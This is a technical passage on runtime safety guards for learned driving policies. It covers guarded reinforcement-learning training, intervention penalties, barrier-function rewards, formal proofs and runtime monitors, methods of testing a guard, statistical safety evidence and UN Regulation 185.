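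## Training a driving policy with the guard in place

Engineers usually add a guard to a network that has finished training. This doesn't change the network itself, so if it tends to brake too late, the guard has to correct it at every queue of traffic. If engineers also run the guard during training, the network may learn to drive in a way that needs fewer corrections.

Most research on training with the guard in place uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a network, called a *policy*, proposes an action at each time step and a formula scores the result with a number called the *reward*. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts the policy so that its actions earn more total reward.

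Without a guard, a policy has to crash during training to learn to avoid crashes, so engineers mostly train it in simulators. A reliable guard lets the policy explore without crashing, and might one day allow training on a real car. For networks that imitate human drivers, engineers can instead add the guard's corrections to the training data, as Kuutti and colleagues did with their weak network.

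### Four ways to restrict an action

Suppose a car is closing on slower traffic. The guard permits accelerations between −6 and −1 m/s², and the policy proposes 2 m/s².

- *Action masking* removes unsafe options before the policy chooses. If the policy picks from a list of −6, −3, −1, 0 and 2, the last two disappear.
- *Action projection* executes the closest permitted action, which is −1.
- *Action replacement* discards the proposal and executes another action that the guard has verified, such as full braking at −6.
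- *State-dependent action bounds* fit the policy's whole output range into the permitted range. The policy outputs a number *z* between −1 and 1, and the car receives *l* + (*u* − *l*)(*z* + 1)/2, where *l* and *u* are the present lower and upper bounds. An output of 0.5 gives −2.25 m/s² here. On an open road, with bounds of −6 and 2, the same output gives zero.

After each step, the algorithm records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The policy's choice and the executed action are the same with masking but differ with state-dependent bounds. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen record the policy's choice, *z*, and treat its conversion into the executed action as part of the environment.

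When the guard projects or replaces an action, the algorithm can record either the proposed action or the executed one. If it records the proposed 2 m/s², its data show that a request to accelerate makes the car slow down. This is consistent as long as the guard stays in place, because the same request will have the same effect next time. If it records the executed action, the data describe the car correctly, but the policy didn't choose that action. This violates the assumption of *on-policy* algorithms that every recorded action came from the current policy, but *off-policy* algorithms can also learn from other actions.

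*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own experiments, found that recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement. Replacement changes actions more, so the policy would rarely have chosen the action that was executed. The survey recommends recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from the reward when the guard changes it. It advises against projection because projection intervened more often than replacement and was complicated to program. That advice is based on two test problems, and projection has since worked well in simulated traffic.

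Projection also hides differences between proposals. In the example, proposed accelerations of 2, 1 and 0 m/s² all become −1 and earn the same reward, so the algorithm can't learn from the reward that 0 was the least bad. State-dependent bounds avoid this because each output produces a different action, but the output then has no meaning without the bounds. An output of 1 means the highest permitted value, so if a perception error raises a speed bound from 20 to 30 m/s, the car's target speed rises too. A policy that outputs speeds directly might still have output 20.

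Masking and bounds both work poorly when the set of permitted actions has an awkward shape. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right but not drive straight on, and a single range of steering angles can't express that.

### How a guard can hide the cost of a bad proposal

A car travelling at 15 m/s has to stop behind a queue 60 m ahead, and the reward falls by one point for every second it takes. A policy that brakes gently at 3 m/s² stops the car after 6.5 s. If the policy never brakes, the guard brakes at 6 m/s² at the last moment and stops the car after 5.25 s. The policy that never brakes therefore scores higher, and the training data doesn't include the crash that would have followed without the guard.

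An *intervention penalty* removes this advantage. If each intervention subtracts even a fraction of a point, the policy scores higher by braking before the guard does. However, it can still brake at 6 m/s² at the last moment without a penalty, so engineers who want gentle stops must reward them separately. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the correction, the algorithm can also use it to learn which proposals were closest to acceptable. In the earlier example, the proposals of 2, 1 and 0 m/s² are corrected by 3, 2 and 1 m/s².

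Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this dependence directly, using a simulated robot instead of a car. The robot had to reach a goal on a flat surface without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained it with and without a guard, and with and without a safety reward that penalised proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or needed correction. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal in 1,000 random layouts.

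| Training | Tested with the guard | Tested without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| No guard or safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Guard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Guard and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the guard, the policy trained with only a guard did worse than the one trained with no protection. The safety reward accounts for most of the good behaviour without a guard, since adding a guard to training with the reward made too little difference to detect in 1,000 trials. Guarded training did seem to help when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The policy trained with both the guard and the reward then scored 91.7 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the reward alone.

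### Racing under a supervisor

In *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*, Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023) trained policies to drive one-tenth-scale F1TENTH race cars in a simulator at up to 6 m/s. Their guard, which they call a supervisor, uses a set of safe states calculated in advance for each track. If the proposed action would take the car outside that set, the supervisor replaces it with a safe one. When a program chose speeds and steering angles at random, the supervisor replaced about three-quarters of these actions, and the car did not crash on any of four tracks.

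During training, the algorithm treats each intervention as a crash. It gives the proposed action a reward of −1, ends the attempt, and starts a new one from the state in which the supervisor leaves the car. It learns nothing from the replacement action. A single safe lap can contain many interventions, so the policy gets far more practice at avoiding them. On one track, the supervisor intervened about 50 times per 100 steps at first, and about five times per 100 after 3,000 steps. Guarded training took 10,000 steps in total, compared with 50,000 for ordinary training.

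Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor and tested both groups of policies with speed limited to 5 m/s. On the MCO track, the policies trained with the guard succeeded in every test, while the ordinary ones succeeded in 45 per cent. The guard-trained policies also succeeded more often on the other three tracks, but their laps were slower on all four. On one track, they mostly drove at 3 to 4 m/s, while the ordinary ones stayed near the limit.

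The two groups had different rewards, so the guard may not explain the whole difference. But the reward in guarded training rose with the square of the speed, which should encourage fast driving near the limit more strongly than the other group's reward. The caution therefore probably came from the intervention penalty, which penalizes the policy as much for reaching the edge of the safe set as for hitting a wall.

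### Speed and position bounds on a simulated motorway

De Cooman and colleagues, from KU Leuven and Ford, trained a policy to choose a target speed and a position across a three-lane motorway. The upper bound on speed is

√(*u*² + 2*b*(*d* − *s*)),

where *u* is the leader's speed, *b* is the hardest braking of both cars, *d* is the gap and *s* is a minimum distance to keep. If the leader is 40 m ahead at 20 m/s, *b* is 6 m/s² and *s* is 10 m, the car may travel at up to 27.6 m/s. Another pair of bounds keeps the target position within the nearest strip of road where the car would have enough room to the vehicles ahead and behind.

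In ten training runs for each method, the policies with bounds never crashed, even at the start, and reached their final performance after about 200,000 steps. The policies without bounds took about 800,000 steps, never entirely stopped crashing and never drove as well. De Cooman and colleagues point out that a policy with bounds doesn't have to learn basic traffic rules, so faster learning is to be expected.

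The bounds stayed in place during testing, so the study doesn't measure how the policy would drive without them. The formula assumes that the car reacts instantly. With a brake delay of half a second, the car in the example would travel 13.8 m before slowing, more than the 10 m it was meant to keep in reserve.

### Turning a barrier function into a reward

A barrier function can also guide training when no guard is running. The braking barrier requires d*h*/d*t* + α*h* to be at least zero, so any shortfall below zero measures how bad an action is.

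In the earlier example with α at 0.5 per second, a car at 15 m/s and 30 m from a stationary obstacle has to brake at 3.75 m/s². The shortfall is 9.4 m/s if the car holds its speed and 5.6 m/s if it brakes at 1.5 m/s². Dividing these by an invented scale of 10 m/s gives penalties of 0.94 and 0.56. A reward that penalised only collisions would be the same for both actions, because the car hasn't hit anything yet.

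Xu and Alrifaee (2026) used a reward of this kind in *Beyond Safety Filtering* for several small vehicles at a simulated junction. The vehicles had a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s, and they shared their positions by radio. In one-minute tests, a policy gained a point for each vehicle that reached its exit and lost one for each collision, with a small deduction for harsh driving. Xu and Alrifaee compared the barrier reward with two common alternatives, one that penalises a short time to collision and one that penalises a short distance. They also calculated how much a guard would have corrected each policy's actions, but did not apply the corrections.

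| Safety reward | Average score over all settings tried | Best score | Correction needed by the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The averages depend on which settings the researchers happened to try. With the best settings, the barrier reward only narrowly beat time to collision. Its main advantage in this test was that it was easier to tune, because it had one safety setting instead of two and its results varied much less between settings.

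Results from a later study involving the same researchers are less favourable to this reward. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, simulated full-size cars on maps of a real roundabout and a real junction in Aachen. They tested policies without a guard on the map used for training and on the other map.

| Safety reward in training | Collisions per km, same map | Collisions per km, new map |
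|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| Barrier, one step ahead | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Barrier, until every vehicle has stopped | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The one-step reward penalises an action only when a violation is imminent. The small vehicles could stop from top speed in 0.2 s, or two time steps, so a late warning was still useful. A full-size car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 2.3 s, or 23 steps. This difference in scale may be why the one-step reward did well in the first study and poorly in the second. The longer-range version simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and uses the smallest clearance that occurs, so it penalises an action as soon as braking would no longer be enough.

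### Guarded training for several vehicles

Xu and colleagues turned the same calculation into a guard. Every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, then projects its own action onto the set of permitted actions. When two vehicles are close, the guard divides between them the room they can safely give up, so neither needs to know the other's command. Braking along the route is always permitted, so the guard always has an action available in the simulation, a property called *recursive feasibility*.

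As a hard test, the guard was first added to ten policies from an early stage of training, which drove fast and collided often. On the two maps, collisions fell from 1.39 per km to zero. Guards that looked only one step ahead still allowed between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per km, and each of these collisions followed a step at which the guard had found no permitted action.

Next, they trained the same policies further with the guard running, on both the familiar and the new map. The algorithm recorded the action the policy proposed, and the reward included a penalty proportional to how much the guard changed the speed and steering.

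| Further training | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, without a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision reward, no guard | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| Longer-range barrier reward, no guard | 0.96 | about 0.04 |
| Guard and intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |

Before this training, the policies had collided 0.89 times per km in the same unguarded test. Training with the guard and training with the barrier reward produced about equally safe policies, but only the guard prevented collisions during training. Model predictive shielding, which replaces actions instead of projecting them, did as well on both counts when combined with the penalty. Xu and colleagues never trained a policy with a guard but no penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty contributed. In the robot experiment by Yang and colleagues, a similar reward accounted for most of the difference.

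A rate of 0.04 collisions per km still means one every 25 km, so removing the guard would be irresponsible, even though the policies had learned a lot from it.

A policy can also learn behavior that the guard does not forbid. In a final test, the trained policies and their guard replaced the human drivers of 1,264 vehicles in recordings of the roundabout. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. When a circulating car was 3.9 s away, human drivers entered ahead of it half the time. The policies reached that rate at 1.4 s. The guard contains no right-of-way rule, so the policies entered whenever it allowed them to, even if the car with priority had to brake. The ride was also much rougher, with about four times the jerk of the human drivers, because neither the reward nor the guard limited jerk.

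### When a guard leads a policy into unfamiliar states

A guard can also cause problems for a trained policy by putting it in situations that were absent from its training. Suppose a policy has learned to pass parked vans without slowing, and the guard detects an oncoming car and stops the vehicle 2 m behind a van. The policy has never started from a standstill so close to a van, so its good test results are little help in predicting what it will propose next. If it keeps proposing to drive into the van, the guard will keep overriding it, and the car will stay where it is and block the road.

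The extra timeouts in the tests by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fit this pattern, though a cautious guard would cause some delay with any policy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the guard changed 13.7 per cent of actions before further training and 6.1 per cent after it. Some of that improvement may have come from practice in the states the guard creates, but the policies also became safer in general. A better test would compare a policy's proposals just after an intervention with its proposals in similar traffic at other times.

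A policy trained only with a working guard has never been 10 m from a wall at 15 m/s, so it has not been trained to limit the damage if the guard fails. Unguarded training with a barrier reward does reach such states, and the longer-range reward still favours actions that improve the situation. There is a good case for doing some training without the guard in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and keeping the guard on for any training on a real vehicle.

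### From simulators to full-size cars

All the driving results in these studies come from simulation. Yang and colleagues ran their policies on a real humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a guard, but a walking robot has much more time to stop than a car.

In the motorway and roundabout studies, the simulated cars went exactly where their wheels pointed. Xu and colleagues' guard used the same equations of motion as the simulator, so its predictions of the car's own motion were perfect. A real car's tyres slip and its brakes respond late, so the guard would sometimes be wrong, and the policy would learn from those errors too. The racing supervisor also depends on an accurate position for the car. When Evans and colleagues added random position errors of typically 20 cm, the randomly driven car still completed almost every lap, but with errors of about 60 cm it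 usually crashed.

The roundabout tests contained no pedestrians or cyclists, and every vehicle ran the same guard and shared its route without delay. The guard required a clearance of only 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm from the edge of the lane. A real car would need wider margins to allow for measurement error. With those margins, the guard would reject many of the gaps that the policy had learned to take, so engineers would probably have to retrain the policy.

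## Proof, testing and the safety case for a guard

Every proof about a guard has the form "if these assumptions hold, this property holds". The table lists the assumptions and the resulting property for three guards from earlier sections: openpilot's torque cap on General Motors cars, an RSS distance guard with the values that gave a 40.4 m gap, and a predictive guard that keeps a fail-safe trajectory in reserve. All three guarantees also require that the guard's code is correct, that its processor works and that no command can bypass it.

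| | Torque cap | Distance guard | Predictive guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The system's steering torque never exceeds 3 Nm | The car never runs into the vehicle ahead | The car never drives into another road user |
| Sensing | None | The guard detects the vehicle ahead, never overestimates its distance or speed, and never underestimates the car's own speed | The guard detects everyone who could reach the car's path, allows for anyone hidden, and has positions within a stated error |
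| Braking and steering | The steering unit delivers no more torque than the message requests | The car can brake at 4 m/s² or harder | The car can follow the fail-safe trajectory within a stated error on the present road surface |
| Timing | None | Braking starts within 0.5 s, and the car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² until then | The car switches to the stored trajectory before the last point where it would work |
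| Other road users | None | The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and doesn't reverse, and nobody cuts in closer than the safe gap | Everyone stays within the assumed limits on acceleration, speed and direction |
| At the start | None | The gap is safe | The car has a verified fail-safe trajectory |

Writing a guarantee out in full can expose an unnoticed assumption. The rate limit on those General Motors cars applies to each message, so a faulty program that sent messages ten times as fast as usual would reach 3 Nm in 0.09 s instead of 0.9 s. Any claim about how fast the torque rises therefore needs either an assumption about message timing or a check against a clock. openpilot's guard includes a clock check that limits the change in torque over each quarter of a second.

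### Comparing the car with its model

Some assumptions can fail during a journey, so the car needs to check them as it drives. At Carnegie Mellon University, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that derives these checks from the model engineers used in the proof.

The model has two parts, one for what the controller may do and one for how the car then moves. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the controller might choose, every 0.1 s, either full braking or any acceleration *a* that satisfies

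*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*),

where *T* is 0.1 s. The right-hand side is the distance the car covers before the next check plus its stopping distance from there. The second part of the model contains the equations of motion, in which the distance shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *a*. Engineers then use KeYmaera X, the proof checker from the section on safe distance, to prove that no run of this model ends in a collision. The model leaves open how the controller picks among the permitted accelerations, so the proof also covers a neural network that does the picking.

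ModelPlex turns the proved model into formulas that a computer can evaluate during the drive, and proves that a car which satisfies them is behaving as the model allows. It produces three kinds of check:

- A *controller monitor* tests each command before the car acts on it. At 15 m/s and 20.5 m from the obstacle, with 6 m/s² of braking available, it accepts a request to hold speed, which needs 20.25 m, and rejects an acceleration of 2 m/s², which needs 20.8 m.
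- A *model monitor* compares each measurement with the previous one. After 0.1 s of braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s, the speed should be 14.4 m/s. If it is 14.7 m/s, the brakes are delivering only 3 m/s² and the proof no longer covers the car.
- A *prediction monitor* checks that the car would stay safe through the next cycle even if its motion differed from the model by a bounded amount.

Real measurements never match a model exactly, so engineers have to build a tolerance into it. The weak brakes in this example would still show up with a tolerance of 0.1 m/s.

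The alarm may come too late to help, though. If the car in the example waits until the last moment to brake, 18.75 m from the obstacle, the model monitor detects the problem within 0.1 s. But with poor grip the car needs 37.5 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s. The poor grip did not show in the car's motion until it braked. A model monitor is therefore most useful for things the car does all the time, such as steering, and least useful for emergency braking. It also has only the car's measurements, so if perception misses the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to compare and raises no alarm.

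### Proving a whole journey in pieces

A proof about one obstacle on a straight road covers very little of a real journey, and nobody can list every traffic scene. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the journey into three types of situation. In a *road configuration*, the car has no junction in view and must respond only to what is ahead in its lane. In a *merging configuration*, it joins a road where others have priority. In a *crossing configuration*, its route crosses a junction that other vehicles can enter.

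Each type has its own control policy, in which the car first slows down to keep the risk under control, then accelerates out of the situation. Bozga and Sifakis argue that the critical cases involve only the car, one oncoming vehicle whose route may cross the car's, and one vehicle ahead, beyond the crossing point. They prove that the whole journey is safe if each policy is safe within its own free space and the changes from one configuration to the next meet some simple conditions.

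Without the conditions on these changes, a car could cross a junction safely at 15 m/s and then meet a stationary queue 10 m beyond it. The road policy would then start in a state where it could not prevent a crash.

This method makes the proof much more manageable because engineers can verify each policy separately. Bozga and Sifakis intend the policies to drive the car themselves, and think end-to-end AI systems don't offer the necessary guarantees. The same policies could probably also guard a learned driver, for example by limiting its speed.

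The method makes two large assumptions, that a separate perception module supplies a correct map of the surroundings and that other road users obey the traffic rules. For example, a car might be waiting at a junction where a building limits its view of the priority road to 60 m. The car needs 4 s to cross, accelerating at 2 m/s². Traffic at the 50 km/h limit covers 56 m in that time, so if the road looks empty, the car can go. But a driver just out of view at 72 km/h would arrive after 3 s, while the car was still in the junction. Assuming a higher traffic speed would fix this case, but the car would then wait forever at some junctions.

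The crash in Tempe violated both assumptions. The perception software failed to recognise that the pedestrian was crossing, and she was outside a crosswalk. The formal model couldn't have represented her anyway, because its only obstacles are vehicles and signals. Each new type of road user requires an addition to the model and a new proof.

### Four ways to test a guard

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce a fault and observe how the guard responds. They can draw faults from the table of assumptions above, such as a distance reading that is 10 per cent too long, weak brakes, or a message that arrives late. Some faults are hard to detect. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s and its distance reading freezes at 60 m. The guard requires only 40.4 m, so it doesn't act when the leader brakes. The frozen reading is plausible because the gap can stay constant in steady traffic.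 The guard could detect the fault from an old timestamp, or by comparing the gap with a separate measurement of closing speed. The guard passes the test if it prevents the collision or detects the fault in time to start a fallback.

*Failure search* looks for dangerous scenarios in simulation. A cut-in described by six quantities, each with 20 possible values, has 64 million variants, which would take two years to run at one second each. Instead of running them all, an optimiser changes the scenario after each run to reduce the smallest gap between the cars, until they collide or it runs out of time. This can quickly find failures that random testing would miss, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road. It may also find nothing because it searched poorly, even if failures exist.

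*Log replay* runs the guard on recordings of real drives. Nearly all of these drives ended without incident, so most interventions are likely to be false, which makes replay an easy way to count false interventions. However, once the guard intervenes, the recording no longer shows what would have happened. If the guard had braked at 3 m/s² for one second, the car would have been 4.5 m behind its recorded position one second after the braking ended, and the driver behind might have reacted.

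In *silent operation*, also called shadow mode, the guard runs in a real car but only records what it would have done. This tests it with real sensors, computing delays and current traffic, without putting the driver behind at risk. Engineers can compare each recorded intervention with what happened next. If the person driving also braked hard within a second or two, the intervention was probably correct.

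Silent operation reveals little about missed interventions, because most of them pass without a crash and leave nothing to investigate. It also doesn't test the brakes, the switch to the fallback or the fallback itself. If a person is driving, the guard mostly encounters situations that human driving leads to, which may be quite different from those the learned driver would create.

### How much a clean record proves

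Suppose each trial of a guard fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for a small *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If it were any higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. A single failure in *N* trials raises the bound from about 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*.

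The same rule applies to distance. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation compared automated cars with American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with this confidence, that their rate is no higher. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in 2026, which would have been too few to show this even without any deaths.

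Mileage is a worse measure for a guard than for a whole car, because the guard's ability to catch dangerous proposals is tested only when the learned driver makes one. If that happens once every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), a million miles contain only 100 tests. Even if the guard catches all 100 proposals, its true miss rate could be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the learned driver becomes ten times safer, the next million miles contain only about ten tests, and the upper bound from those miles rises to about 26 per cent, even if the guard again misses none.

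Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous proposals in a day, but they must be independent and resemble those that occur on the road. Three thousand runs through the same junction at slightly different speeds are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. Earlier trials also count for less after a software update, unless developers can show that the update doesn't affect what the trials tested.

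### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case combines proofs and test results in one argument that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proof for the distance guard shows that the car can run into the vehicle ahead only if an assumption fails. The rate of such crashes therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates at which the assumptions fail, even if the failures are related. The rates below are invented.

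| Assumption | Main evidence | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| The guard detects and measures the vehicle ahead correctly | Drives with a second, more accurate sensor | 2 |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² or harder | Track tests on different surfaces | 3 |
| Braking starts within 0.5 s | Timing analysis and fault injection | 0.5 |
| The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Vehicle data and traffic recordings | 1 |

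These rates add up to 6.5 failures per million hours. If the target is one per million hours, a better proof won't help, and the makers should improve the brakes first. Each rate also needs its own evidence. By the 3/*N* rule, a claim of one failure per million hours needs three million hours without a failure if driving is the only evidence.

The table leaves out the assumption that no vehicle cuts in closer than the safe gap. In ordinary traffic, this assumption may fail once an hour. If it then takes 10 s to reopen the gap, the proof doesn't apply for about 0.3 per cent of driving time. The safety case needs a separate argument for those seconds, for example that vehicles very rarely brake hard just after cutting in.

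ISO 21448 complements ISO 26262 by covering hazards that arise without a malfunction. It directs engineers to look for *triggering conditions*, such as worn paint or low sun, that turn a limit of the design into dangerous behaviour. Engineers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show, through tests and driving, that few unknown ones remain. A guard needs this analysis as much as the learned driver does, because it can brake for a shadow without having a fault in the ISO 26262 sense.

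ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for car components that use machine learning. It covers a network's safety requirements, its training and test data, the argument that the network meets those requirements, and monitoring after release. For a guarded system, the standard is most useful for hazards that the guard doesn't address, because there the safety case has to rely on the network itself.

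### UN Regulation 185

The safety case is also the basis of the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. A Global Technical Regulation (GTR) also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both texts have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, as listed by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

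Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Member countries have six months to object from 30 July, the date of the formal notice (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the process would take roughly one month. The GTR has no direct legal force, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. NHTSA invited views on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) to inform the US position, but the law firm Sidley expects in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text as regulation.

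**Safe behaviour.** Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, summarises the overall standard as driving at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The duties apply in normal driving, in critical situations and after failures. The January draft of the GTR, quoted by Sidley, requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Much of this resembles the RSS promise, but without formulas. The draft sets no numerical limits and requires no particular technology, so a manufacturer doesn't need a guard. The older UN Regulation 157 does give a formula for which cut-ins a car must handle. Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to compare the system with a human driver, provided they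 explain their method.

**Fallback.** Some systems may hand control back to a person, and others must manage without one. According to AUTOCRYPT, a system of the first kind must check that the person is ready, and must bring the car to a *mitigated risk condition* if nobody responds. This is the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition in the section on fallbacks. According to another guidance proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where it should end up. The guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on. Under SAE's narrow reading of the reporting rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer need not report a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. If that reading prevails, regulators may never learn about a car that stops just beyond the crest of a hill, unless something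 else makes the event reportable.

**Safety management and monitoring.** Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life and support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world driving. After release, they must monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events, and each vehicle must record data for investigators. Japan's representative explained at WP.29's March session that the rules rely more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is sensible for systems too varied for one fixed test, but approval then depends heavily on whether the authority has the expertise to find a weak assumption in a manufacturer's argument.

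The details are still changing, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Such a plan would matter for guards because a wrong limit in a software update can reach every car on the same day.

### Can a guard justify a lower standard for the learned driver?

Engineers can verify a simple guard thoroughly, which lets them accept a learned driver that they could never verify to the same level. The company comma relies on this when it lets users replace openpilot's network, and ISO 26262 permits a version of it when the guard is sufficiently independent and is assigned the strictest requirement. For example, if a learned driver makes a dangerous proposal once every 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000 of them, a dangerous proposal reaches the vehicle once every 10 million hours.

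Critics reply that a guard covers only the hazards it represents. A distance guard doesn't read traffic lights, and the guard in the simulated roundabout had no right-of-way rule. If *r* is the rate of dangerous proposals, *c* the share that involve hazards the guard represents, and *m* the share of those that it misses, dangerous proposals reach the vehicle at the rate

*r*(1 − *c* + *cm*).

With *c* at 90 per cent, the rate in the example is about once every 10,000 hours, 1,000 times as often as before. Even a guard that never misses can't reduce the rate much further. The rate would return to once every 10 million hours only if the learned driver made a dangerous proposal no more than about once every million hours.

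The reply seems right about the driver as a whole, but a guard can still reduce the evidence needed for one hazard at a time. If a guard with its own sensors reliably prevents collisions with the vehicle ahead, the network's makers need less evidence about its following distance and can concentrate on red lights and pedestrians. They must also repeat this assessment when they retrain the network, because an update can change which mistakes it makes, and therefore *c*, even if the guard stays the same. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through developers' own processes, including change control, to avoid a new approval for each model update (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under such a system, the developer would be mainly responsible for this reassessment.

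Published tests show roughly how much a guard can compensate for a planner's failures. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard reduced failed routes in unfamiliar scenes by a factor of only 1.6, while SafetyNet's fallback layer reduced simulated collisions by a factor of about 20. A developer with a layer like SafetyNet's might therefore accept a planner with 20 times the otherwise tolerable collision rate, but not 10,000 times, and only in traffic like that in the simulation.
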